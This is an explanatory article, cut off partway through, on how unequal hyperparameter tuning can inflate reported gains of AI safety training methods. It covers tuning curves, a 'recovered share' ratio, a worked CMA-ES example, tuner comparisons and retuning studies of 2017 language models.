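# Do under-tuned baselines inflate the reported gains of AI safety training? Equal-budget tuning with CMA-ES

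## Why a comparison of training methods depends on how each was tuned

Developers use safety training to make a language model refuse dangerous requests, or keep refusing them after someone has trained it further. A paper that proposes a new safety training method usually compares it with one or more baselines, which are simpler or older methods. Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's weights), the batch size (how many examples go into a step) or the strength of a penalty. Good settings can raise a method's score a great deal. If researchers search hard for good settings for their own method but run the baseline with the settings that came with its code, they will tend to report a gain even when the two methods are equally good. This is a general problem in machine learning.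 Lourie, Cho and He wrote in *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) that it is often hard to tell a better method from a better-tuned one.

In a typical safety example, a company fine-tunes a chat model, training it further on examples of the company's own task. The model often becomes less safe, even when the examples are harmless. *HyperSafe* (2026), which proposes a repair for such models, reports that the harmful response rate (the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely) averaged 1–5% before ordinary fine-tuning and 19–31% after.

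A researcher might add a penalty to fine-tuning to keep the model from drifting far from the original. The natural baseline is the same fine-tuning without the penalty. If both use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, even the baseline has many hyperparameters. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences of this kind, the LoRA runs use a rank of 8 (the size of the added matrices), a scaling factor of 4 and a dropout of 0.1 (the share of units that training switches off at random). The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs (passes through the data) are set separately for each task, following earlier papers.

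A trial is one training run with one choice of settings, followed by scoring. The researcher runs several trials, keeps the model with the best validation score, and reports how it does on a separate set of test prompts. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who keeps adjusting settings after seeing the test results has turned the test set into a second validation set.

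### What a reported gain consists of

Suppose the paper reports a harmful response rate of 25% for the baseline and 5% for the proposed method. Some of that 20-point gap may be the method's real effect, the difference that remains when both methods run at their best settings. Some may be a difference in tuning, because one method got closer to its best settings than the other. The rest is luck in selection. Training involves chance (the random seed decides the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples), so the trial with the best score is usually also a somewhat lucky one. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. With invented numbers, the gap might build up like this:

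| Harmful response rate | Baseline | Proposed method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over seeds, best possible settings | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Average over seeds, settings actually chosen | 24% | 7% | 17 points |
| The single run in the paper | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

Here the method adds 6 points, tuning adds 11 and luck adds 3. A reader who sees only the last row cannot work out the first.

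There is decent evidence that the effects of settings and luck separate this cleanly, at least outside safety. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models with random settings in each of three tasks. Near the best settings, a score behaved like a fixed effect of the settings plus normally distributed noise from the seed. They checked the noise directly for one image classifier by retraining selected settings 128 times each. Safety scores have been studied less thoroughly. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether safety results survive small variations, such as another seed or one more epoch, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. Every factor investigated shifted the measured safety, often substantially.

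### How the best score grows with the number of trials

The standard way to account for tuning effort in a comparison is the tuning curve, which Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in *Show Your Work* (2019). It gives the expected best validation score from k trials, for every k up to the number of trials run.

The mathematics is short. Let F(y) be the probability that one trial with random settings scores y or less. The best of k independent trials scores y or less only if all k of them do, and the probability of that is F(y) multiplied by itself k times, F(y)^k. The average of this new distribution is the height of the curve at k. (For a harmful response rate, where lower is better, the same argument runs with the minimum.)

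Suppose two methods are equally good, and with random settings the scores of each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected best of k scores is then above the mean by a number of standard deviations that depends only on k. That number is 1.163 for five trials and 1.539 for ten, according to *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018), and 2.249 for fifty, according to the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

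| Trials | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 67.7 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 71.2 |

Although the two methods do not differ, a researcher who runs 50 trials of one and a single trial of the baseline will find an average gap of 11 points. With five baseline trials, the average gap is still more than 5 points.

A separate test set removes most of the gap that comes from luck, but little of the gap that comes from tuning. If two models differ only by seed, the one that looks better on validation prompts may be no better on test prompts, but if they differ in learning rate, it probably is. Bajgar and colleagues put this into a formula. Under a bivariate normal model, the expected gain on the test set is the number in the table, times the standard deviation of the test scores, times the correlation between validation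 and test scores. When only the seed varied, they measured a correlation of 0.10 for an image classifier and 0.18 for a reading-comprehension model. When they also varied the reading model's hyperparameters, the correlation rose to 0.83. In the example above, the winner of 50 trials would have an expected test score of about 61.1 with a correlation of 0.10, and 69.3 with a correlation of 0.83.

The example exaggerates the benefit of extra trials because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Real methods have a best attainable score, so their tuning curves flatten sooner. For the reading model, the expected test accuracy of the best model was 61.3% with one trial, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with twenty. The gain over a single trial was thus 2.0 points after five trials and 2.2 after twenty, whereas with normally distributed scores it would have grown to about 3.2. Once a search is close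 to the best attainable score, further trials mostly select for lucky seeds.

The number of random trials needed to find a near-optimal setting varies with the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained language models of different sizes with random settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, five random trials would include at least one such setting about 34% of the time for the small model and 81% of the time for the larger one. These were pretraining runs scored by prediction loss, and the pattern may differ for safety fine-tuning of models with billions of parameters. If it does carry over, limiting a baseline to five trials puts it at a much greater disadvantage in experiments on small models than in experiments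 on larger ones.

Unequal tuning budgets can also reverse a ranking. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random tuning trials each for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the network had the higher expected accuracy after that. They also reran four models from a paper that introduced a dataset for textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper's proposed model needed about 20 trials before its expected score matched the published one, while the simplest baseline needed two. With a large budget, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the best model changed with the budget.

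Readers can rarely tell from a paper how each method was tuned. In a random sample of fifty experimental papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, Dodge and colleagues found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

### Estimating the curve from a few trials

The estimator of Dodge and colleagues uses the scores from one random search to estimate the average best score of a k-trial search, so a 50-trial search, for example, doesn't have to be run hundreds of times. It sorts the N scores from worst to best, gives the j-th score the weight (j/N)^k − ((j−1)/N)^k, and adds up the weighted scores. For three trials scoring 55, 60 and 68, the estimate is 61.0 for k = 1, 63.9 for k = 2 and 65.4 for k = 3.

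The last figure is below 68, the best score of the three trials, because the estimator draws from the observed scores with replacement and so sometimes misses the best one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average for any budget above one trial. Their unbiased version averages the best score over all distinct subsets of k trials, which here gives 65.3 for k = 2 and 68 for k = 3. In a simulation with searches of 25 trials, the bias meant that the original estimator on average gave the wrong winner for budgets between 20 and 25.

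Estimates are still noisy after the bias is removed. Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers on two different samples of 25 trials. In one sample, the more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in the other it never did. They therefore put confidence bands around the curve, and they prefer the median to the mean because the median is easy to interpret (half of all searches do better) and has tighter bands. Bounding the curve up to k trials at 80% confidence takes about 6.25 times k trials, so a comparison at 50 trials would need over 300 per method, which few safety papers could run.

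All of these formulas require independent trials, as in random search. They fail for algorithms that choose later trials based on earlier ones, such as CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Estimating the tuning curve of such an algorithm requires several complete searches.

### The recovered share

A published comparison rarely comes with tuning curves. Sometimes, though, a later paper tunes the baseline properly, and then one ratio sums up what happened to the gain:

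recovered share = (tuned baseline − default baseline) / (proposed method − default baseline)

The recovered share is the fraction of the reported gain that tuning the baseline achieves alone. The formula also works for harmful response rates, where lower is better, because the minus signs cancel. In the earlier example, the default baseline has a rate of 25% and the proposed method has a rate of 5%. If tuning lowers the baseline's rate only to 23%, the recovered share is 0.1, and little of the gain came from a badly tuned baseline. If tuning lowers it to 6%, the share is 0.95, and tuning accounts for almost all of the gain. If tuning lowers it to 3%, the share is 1.1, which means the tuned baseline beats the proposed method as published.

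A recovered share near or above 1, like the 1.1 in the last result, shows that the published comparison does not support its claim. The proposed method could still be better, because it may have been badly tuned as well. If it would reach 1% after a proper search, then it is the better method, and the share of 1.1 came from tuning only the baseline, which is the original mistake in reverse. Judging the new method requires a search on both sides.

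The ratio also becomes unstable when the reported gain is small. If the proposed method beats the default baseline by 2 points and changing the random seed shifts each score by 1 or 2, the ratio could take almost any value. The tuned baseline's score is subject to the winner's curse too, because the search selected that configuration for its high score.

### Equal trials, equal compute, equal effort

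Giving every method the same budget can mean at least three things, the simplest of which is running the same number of trials. But some trials take much longer than others. In the sentiment experiment, a training run took 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics processor and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so fifty trials each would give the network 25 times as much training time. When models differ in size, Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average computation per trial. How the budget is measured can change which method comes out best. When Dodge and colleagues measured it in time, one way of representing words performed best below about two hours, another between roughly six hours and a day, and a third at ten days.

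Equal compute is also biased, because it favours methods that need little compute per trial and have few settings to tune. Neither measure captures human effort. People who have used a method for years know which learning rates to try, so they can search a narrow range around a good value and succeed in a handful of trials. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully account for this, and suggest there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. Lourie and colleagues point out that any method looks easy to tune if the search space is small enough, so fair comparisons need fair search spaces. The months that the inventors of a new safety method spent adjusting it by hand are also part of its tuning budget, but a count of trials doesn't include them.

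Bista asks only that the baseline have a comparable opportunity to perform well, which need not mean identical settings. In practice, researchers often equalize other things. *SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a reusable safety module for fine-tuned models, equalizes data and measurement. According to its appendix on fairness, every method gets the same 9,000 task examples, every method that needs safety data gets the same 3,000 safety examples, and one judge scores them all. The hyperparameters of each baseline follow the original papers or official code. These settings have the advantage of coming from people who knew the baseline well, but those people chose them for their own experiments, and settings that work well for one model and dataset may work poorly for another.

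A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be valid if the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would only have widened its lead, as Dodge and colleagues point out. When a safety paper's method beats baselines that were tuned harder, the evidence for it is stronger than it would be with equal budgets. The result is inconclusive when the winning method had the larger budget.

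### Safety and capability at once

The discussion so far assumes a single score, but safety comparisons have at least two, because a model that refuses every request has a harmful response rate of zero and is useless. *HyperSafe* therefore reports both a harmful response rate below 1% and task accuracy within one percentage point of the fine-tuned model. Broken models can also distort safety figures. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned 264 models and excluded 19 for extreme losses of utility, of up to 85%, on the grounds that a model incapable of coherent conversation provides no information about safety.

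When trials are scored on both safety and accuracy, it is not always obvious which one is best. Suppose a search over penalty strengths produces three models. The first answers 1% of harmful prompts and gets 60% of its task right, the second 4% and 75%, and the third 12% and 80%. Tuning for safety alone picks the first, and tuning for accuracy alone picks the third. A rule that takes the safest model with at least 74% accuracy picks the second. Bista suggests a single selection score that starts from performance and subtracts penalties for breaking a cost limit, for the rate of violations and for slowness. Someone still has to choose the size of these penalties, and a different choice can change the ranking. Even with the same number of trials, two methods are treated unequally if one is tuned for safety and the other for accuracy.

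Requiring a minimum level of capability is probably the easiest of these rules to defend, but it reduces the number of usable trials. If only one trial in five meets the minimum, a budget of 50 leaves ten. In the earlier example, that lowers the expected best score from 71.2 to 67.7, assuming that capability and safety vary independently. Another method with the same budget can have several times as many usable trials if nearly all of its trials meet the minimum.

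## How CMA-ES tunes hyperparameters on a fixed budget

A tuning budget fixes how many trials a method gets, and the search algorithm chooses the settings for each trial. Unlike random search, CMA-ES uses the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. It draws a small batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution. Once the models trained with those settings have been scored, it shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the settings that scored best, then repeats the process until the budget runs out.

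Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier introduced CMA-ES in 1996. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) gives the full algorithm with default values for its internal constants. The algorithm uses only the settings and score of each trial, without gradients or any information about how training works, so a researcher can run the same code on a plain fine-tuning baseline and on an elaborate safety method.

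### The steps of one generation

For n hyperparameters, three quantities describe the distribution. The mean m is a list of n numbers, the current best guess at good settings. The step size σ is the overall width. The n × n covariance matrix C describes how wide the distribution is for each setting relative to the others, and how the settings vary together. The researcher chooses the starting m and σ. C starts as the identity matrix, so the distribution is at first equally wide for every setting, and the settings vary independently.

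Each batch of trials is a generation. The default number of trials in it is λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. That gives 6 trials for two hyperparameters, 8 for four and 11 for fourteen. The settings of trial k are

x_k = m + σ y_k, with y_k drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C

so y_k is the trial's step away from the mean, measured in units of σ.

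When all λ models have scores, the algorithm sorts them from best to worst. The trial in place i gets a raw weight of ln((λ+1)/2) − ln i, which is positive for the better half and negative for the worse half. The algorithm then rescales the positive weights so that they sum to 1. With six trials they are 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. From here on, y_1 is the step of the best trial, y_2 that of the second best, and so on. The mean moves by

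m ← m + σ s, where s = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + … over the positive weights

In words, the new mean is a weighted average of the better half of the trials.

Next comes the step size. The algorithm keeps a fading record of the mean's recent moves, which Hansen calls an evolution path:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ (2 − c_σ) μ_eff) · C^(−1/2) s

The constant c_σ sets how quickly old moves fade. Multiplying by C^(−1/2) undoes the stretching of the cloud, so that a move along its long axis doesn't count as unusually large. The quantity μ_eff is 1 divided by the sum of the squared positive weights, and measures how many trials the average effectively includes (about 2.0 out of six). The square root keeps the path at a standard length when the scores are pure chance. The algorithm then compares the path's actual length with that standard:

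σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ / d_σ) (‖p_σ‖ / E − 1)]

E is the average length of a standard normal vector in n dimensions (1.25 when n = 2), and d_σ damps the change in σ. When successive moves point the same way, the path is long and σ grows, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance; σ shrinks when the moves cancel and the path is short.

The last step reshapes the cloud. It uses a second path, without the C^(−1/2):

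p_c ← (1 − c_c) p_c + √(c_c (2 − c_c) μ_eff) · s

C ← (1 − c_1 − c_μ Σw_j) C + c_1 p_c p_cᵀ + c_μ Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ

For a step y, the product y yᵀ is a table of all products of pairs of its entries, and adding it to C stretches the cloud along the line through y. The c_1 term is the rank-one update, which stretches the cloud along the direction in which the mean has been travelling. The c_μ term is the rank-mu update. It takes in every trial of the generation, stretching the cloud along the steps of good trials and, through the negative weights, narrowing it along the steps of bad ones. ("Rank" here is a term from matrix algebra and has nothing to do with ranking the scores.)

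The rank-mu update loses the sign of each step, because y and −y give the same product. The path update complements it by adding steps together before taking the product, so opposite steps cancel and consistent ones reinforce each other. Hansen finds the path especially important in small populations, where each generation contains little information.

Two safeguards complete the update. The algorithm multiplies each negative weight by n/‖C^(−1/2) y_i‖², which stops a distant bad trial from removing too much variance. It also leaves s out of p_c when p_σ is unusually long, which keeps C from growing too quickly when the starting σ was far too small.

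All the constants follow from n and λ. These are the values that Hansen's default formulas give:

| | 2 hyperparameters | 4 hyperparameters | 14 hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per generation, λ | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| c_σ | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| d_σ | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| c_c | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| c_1 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| c_μ | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| Complete generations in 50 trials | 8 | 6 | 4 |

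The learning rates for the shape, c_1 and c_μ, fall roughly as 1/n², because CMA-ES has to estimate more separate numbers in C as n grows. There are 3 for two hyperparameters, 10 for four and 105 for fourteen.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a researcher tunes the learning rate and the penalty strength of a safety method, both on a logarithmic scale. The learning rate may run from 10^−6 to 10^−3 and the penalty from 10^−3 to 1, so each range spans three units. The search starts at the centre, (−4.5, −1.5), which means a learning rate of 0.000032 and a penalty of 0.032. The starting σ is 0.5, one sixth of the range. The score is the harmful response rate in per cent, plus one point for each point of task accuracy lost, so lower is better. Here are six made-up trials:

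| Trial | Step y | Log learning rate | Log penalty | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 1.2) | −4.1 | −0.9 | 9 | 0.64 |
| B | (1.4, 0.6) | −3.8 | −1.2 | 12 | 0.28 |
| C | (0.4, 0.2) | −4.3 | −1.4 | 15 | 0.08 |
| D | (0.2, −1.0) | −4.4 | −2.0 | 21 | −0.29 |
| E | (−1.0, 0.4) | −5.0 | −1.3 | 24 | −0.76 |
| F | (−0.6, −0.8) | −4.8 | −1.9 | 30 | −1.16 |

The weighted step is s = 0.64 × (0.8, 1.2) + 0.28 × (1.4, 0.6) + 0.08 × (0.4, 0.2) = (0.94, 0.95). Adding half of this step to the old mean gives (−4.03, −1.02). The best guess is now a learning rate of 0.000093 and a penalty of 0.095, each about three times its old value.

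Both paths start at zero, so p_σ is 1.19 × s = (1.11, 1.13), with a length of 1.59. That is 1.26 times the standard length of 1.25, so the formula raises σ by 8.5%, from 0.50 to 0.54.

To update the covariance matrix C, CMA-ES computes p_c = 1.32 × s = (1.24, 1.26) and multiplies the old C by 0.915. The rank-one update then adds about 0.24 to all four entries, and the rank-mu update subtracts 0.07 from the two diagonal entries and adds 0.02 to the off-diagonal entries. The new matrix has 1.08 and 1.09 on the diagonal and 0.26 off it, which gives a correlation of 0.24 between the two settings. Among the next six trials, those with a high learning rate will therefore tend to have a strong penalty too.

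Nearly all of that correlation comes from the rank-one update. Trials A and F lie on nearly the same diagonal, on opposite sides of the starting point, so in the rank-mu update F's bad score offsets much of A's good one. One generation is weak evidence that the settings depend on each other, since the mean may have risen in both only because it started too low in both. If so, the correlation fades in later generations as the path changes direction.

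### Why it suits an equal-budget comparison

The scores enter only through their order. If the researcher used the logarithm of the score in the example, every number after the table's score column would stay the same. A training run that diverges and gets an absurd score just takes last place, without distorting the rest of the search. (How safety and accuracy combine into one score still matters a great deal, because that changes the order.)

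Trials within a generation don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. With eight processors and four hyperparameters, 48 trials take about as long as six trials run one after another.

Settings in safety training often interact. For example, a higher learning rate may require a stronger penalty on drifting from the original model. Tuning one setting at a time works poorly in such cases, while CMA-ES can stretch its sampling distribution to try changes to both settings together. According to Hansen, learning the shape of this distribution can cut the number of trials by orders of magnitude when settings interact strongly or have very different scales.

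The budget is also easy to state, as the number of generations times λ. Hansen advises leaving the default constants alone, apart from raising λ and possibly slowing the covariance learning on noisy problems, so a researcher has few ways to adjust the tuner in favour of one method. The researcher can still do so through the ranges and the starting point. A search that starts at the centre of the range does better when the researcher has centred the range on a good value, and this advantage may last through the whole search if there are only a few generations.

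### Categories, bounds, noise and short budgets

CMA-ES works on continuous numbers, and a choice between two optimizers, or between three places to insert an adapter, has no mean or direction. The CMA-ES sampler in Optuna, a widely used tuning library, doesn't support these categorical settings and leaves them to a separate sampler, which uses random search by default. Rounding works for whole numbers when the range is wide, but the search can get stuck on a single value when the range is narrow. Optuna has an experimental option that prevents this.

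A normal distribution is also unbounded, so some candidates can fall outside the permitted hyperparameter ranges. In the example, the new mean is about 1.8 standard deviations from the top of both ranges, so roughly one candidate in fifteen would fall outside. Redrawing those candidates is fine if the best settings aren't close to an edge. Otherwise, Hansen suggests scoring the nearest permitted point and adding a penalty that grows with the square of the candidate's distance from it. Moving the candidate itself to the edge is riskier, because the update formulas assume normally distributed steps, and σ can explode or collapse when that assumption is broken.

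Noise affects the search by changing the order of the trials. If retraining with another random seed shifted each score in the example with a standard deviation of 2 points, trials A and B would swap places about one time in seven. The new mean would then be a learning rate of 0.00012 and a penalty of 0.074, close to the original result because the average includes both trials. Noise does more harm late in a search, when the candidates are similar and their scores differ mostly by luck. Hansen warns that the step-size rule fails to find nearly optimal values on very noisy problems.

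One remedy is to train each candidate with several seeds, but that uses up the budget. On a noisy robot-control task, *NeuroEvoBench* (Lange, Tang and Tian, 2023), a benchmark of evolutionary algorithms for neural networks, compared this with testing more candidates, and more candidates always worked better. The experiment trained network weights with a different evolution strategy, so the finding may not carry over to a search with six or eight trials per generation.

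Ties are a related problem because CMA-ES ranks trials by score, and the order among tied trials is arbitrary. With 100 validation prompts, the harmful response rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and a strong safety method may score 0% in half its trials. Hansen treats flat scores as a reason to stop and rethink the score. A safety search could use more prompts, harder prompts or a graded measure of harm.

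The most serious limit for safety research is probably the small number of generations. The covariance matrix C takes roughly 1/(c_1 + c_μ) generations to adapt. With the default constants, that is about 28 trials for two hyperparameters, 69 for four and 510 for fourteen. A 50-trial search over four hyperparameters therefore moves the mean and adjusts the width, but has little time to learn how the settings interact, which is the method's main attraction. Optuna offers a simplified version that adapts faster because it learns only a width for each setting and not the correlations between settings.

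Software can also run more or fewer trials than budgeted. According to *Hyperparameter Tuning with Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, a manual page for the R package mlr3tuning, the package checks the budget only between generations and can exceed it by up to λ − 1 trials. With a limit of 50, a baseline with two hyperparameters would get 54 trials and a method with four would get 56. A budget of 48 avoids the problem because it is a multiple of both population sizes, 6 and 8. The package can also stop early, when the algorithm's convergence rules take effect. Hansen recommends then restarting, possibly with a larger population, instead of leaving the rest of the budget unused.

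### Tests on neural networks

The usual alternative to CMA-ES is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to all finished trials, predicts the scores of untried settings, and picks the most promising one. In *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2016) compared the two on 19 hyperparameters of an image classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They had 30 graphics processors, so they raised λ from the default of 12 to 30. They scaled every setting to between 0 and 1 and started the search at 0.5 with a σ of 0.2.

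They compared CMA-ES with three baselines. Spearmint models the scores with a Gaussian process (a smooth curve with error bars), SMAC models them with a random forest, and TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) models where good and bad trials lie. To avoid choosing poor settings for Spearmint, they ran it with two selection rules, each with its noisy and noiseless options. They also gave TPE the same starting distribution as CMA-ES.

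When trials ran one after another for five minutes each, TPE did best. In the parallel test, each trial trained for 30 minutes, and running them in parallel cut the time for 1,000 trials from 21 days to 17 hours. TPE did well again, but CMA-ES overtook it after about 200 trials, and most of CMA-ES's later candidates had a validation error below 0.4%. Spearmint did poorly and was slow. After 100 trials, it needed about half an hour to propose the next 30. Loshchilov and Hutter call the study a toy example. *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks* (2015), an earlier paper of theirs, describes what they believed was the first use of CMA-ES to tune a deep network. The best validation error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 12% to about 10% over 34 generations of 15 trials each.

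*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison and closer to current practice. It tested nine tuners on a script that trains a language model of about 50 million parameters. Some of the tuners were language-model agents, which read the history of trials and proposed the next one. There were 14 hyperparameters, 13 numeric and one categorical. Each trial trained for five minutes, and each tuner ran three times with different seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run. The score was validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the script's default settings scored about 0.991. The table shows the main results.

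| Tuner | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 340 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 334 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 317 | 11% |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 302 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 431 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 336 | 16% |
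| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 324 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 568 | 56% |
| Agent choosing settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 289 | 1% |

TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES all clearly beat random search, but with three seeds each, the differences among them are too small to rank them. Random search improved on the defaults only about 30% as much as CMA-ES did, even though it ran more trials, because most of its trials quickly ran out of memory. Ferreira and colleagues gave failed trials a score of 100 so that the tuners would learn to avoid such settings, and CMA-ES did this well. If it used the default population, though, it had only about 30 generations, too few to adapt C to so many settings, so its success may owe more to the mean and the step size than to learned correlations.

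Three of the language-model tuners chose settings within the fixed ranges. With Qwen3.5-27B, two of them did worse than random search, and the third did only slightly better, scoring 0.9862. An agent that could rewrite the whole training script came close to the classical tuners when it used Claude Opus 4.6. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result for agents may already be out of date.

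Centaur, the hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues propose, performed best. On 30% of trials, a language model receives the candidate from CMA-ES along with m, σ, C, the five best trials so far and the last 20 trials. It can replace the candidate with its own, and nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates on every result, including those from the replacements. In one case the language model replaced batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 with 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose a more memory-efficient attention pattern. With a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters, Centaur beat all the classical tuners on average, scoring 0.9766. Giving the language model more influence didn't always help, and the score worsened to 0.9902 when the 27-billion-parameter model handled 80% of the trials.

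When comparing safety methods, the spread between seeds is as important as the averages. The best CMA-ES search reached 0.9741 and the worst 0.9829, a gap of 0.0088, which is as large as the average gap between CMA-ES and random search. With only one search per method, two equally good methods could get clearly different scores because one search happened to go better.

### Choosing between tuners

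The best tuner depends on the number of trials per hyperparameter. In *An Evaluation of Sequential Model-Based Optimization for Expensive Blackbox Functions*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013) compared CMA-ES with a version of SMAC built on Gaussian processes, using 24 mathematical test functions. With 10 trials per dimension, SMAC was significantly better on 13 of the 24 functions in at least one of the six dimensionalities tested. With 100 trials per dimension, CMA-ES did better on eight functions and SMAC on seven. This is consistent with Loshchilov and Hutter's result, where the crossover came at 200 trials, or about 10 per hyperparameter. More generally, Raponi, Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimizing with Low Budgets* that Bayesian optimization becomes less efficient as the number of dimensions and the budget grow.

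The Optuna documentation is more conservative, recommending 1,000 to 10,000 trials for CMA-ES, 100 to 1,000 for TPE and up to 500 for its Gaussian-process sampler. Few safety researchers have the budget for 1,000 fine-tuning runs per method. The comparison by Ferreira and colleagues suggests that CMA-ES can be useful with far fewer trials, about 336 for 14 hyperparameters, or 24 per hyperparameter.

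A typical safety comparison might have four hyperparameters and 50 trials, or about 12 trials per hyperparameter. On this evidence, Bayesian optimization or TPE would probably find somewhat better settings than CMA-ES if trials run one at a time. The case for CMA-ES is stronger with many processors and a few hundred trials. Bayesian optimization's own computing time matters little when each trial is a fine-tuning run that takes hours.

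Random search is the weakest of these tuners at finding good settings, but it needs far fewer trials to produce a tuning curve. One random search is enough, whereas five CMA-ES searches of 50 trials each would take 250 trials per method.

A fair comparison doesn't need the best tuner as long as every method gets the same one, but a weak tuner can still bias the result toward the baseline. A proposed safety method often has the baseline's hyperparameters plus a few of its own, and the larger search space is harder to cover with the same number of trials. A short search therefore tends to leave the proposed method further from its best settings than the baseline, which understates the gain.

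### Training weights with CMA-ES

Some researchers also use CMA-ES to train a model's weights directly. Each candidate is then a set of weights instead of a short list of hyperparameters. Scoring it requires only running the model on some questions, whereas scoring hyperparameters requires a training run. Lange and colleagues list fewer than 20 dimensions for their hyperparameter problems and between about 3,400 and 53,000 for their weight-training problems.

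In *ESSA*, Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) apply CMA-ES to language models. They first train LoRA adapters by ordinary fine-tuning, then factor the adapter matrices into fixed directions and singular values, which set how strongly each direction counts. CMA-ES adjusts only the largest singular values. They tried populations of 96, 192, 400 and 608, and 192 gave the best balance of speed and accuracy. One generation of that size has more than half as many candidates as CMA-ES tried in the entire 24-hour comparison of tuners.

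The experiments on Evolutionary Strategies for Scalable Alignment (ESSA) measure accuracy on mathematics problems, not safety. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, ESSA passed 80% accuracy in under 25 minutes, while GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, took more than 50 minutes to come close. Korotyshova and colleagues list one setting for GRPO, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a batch size of 80 and a group size of 4, but they compared several population sizes and adapter ranks for ESSA. GRPO might be considerably faster with a better learning rate, so it is unclear how much of ESSA's lead would remain after equal tuning.

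## Optimizers, language models and adversarial training: earlier results that changed with tuning

No published study appears to have tuned every baseline in a safety comparison with CMA-ES and re-ranked the methods. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers have repeated published comparisons with better-tuned baselines, though mostly using other search algorithms. Retuning reversed the ranking for the language models of 2017. For optimizers, it shrank most of the claimed gains and erased some. In adversarial training, it seemed to erase a newer method's lead, but part of that lead returned when other researchers also tuned the newer method.

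### Recurrent language models in 2017

Before transformers became dominant, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward information from earlier words. The standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997. By 2017, two newer designs had better published scores: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, named after the neural architecture search that selected it from thousands of candidates.

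Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned all three designs in the same way. They fixed the number of parameters at 10 or 24 million. Google Vizier, a Bayesian optimization service, chose the learning rate, the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), several dropout rates and the share of parameters that represent the input words. They ran the tuner until it seemed to have converged. For one LSTM, that took about 1,500 trials, 30 times the 50-trial budget in the earlier examples.

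The table gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 are two small standard text collections. The retuned models have 24 million parameters, and the published ones have 24 to 28 million.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
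| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |

The old LSTM went from last place to first. Its recovered share is 3.0 against the RHN and 2.1 against NAS, so the retuned baseline gained two to three times as much as the new designs had claimed. (The published LSTM had two layers and the best retuned one had four, but a retuned two-layer LSTM still reached 59.6.)

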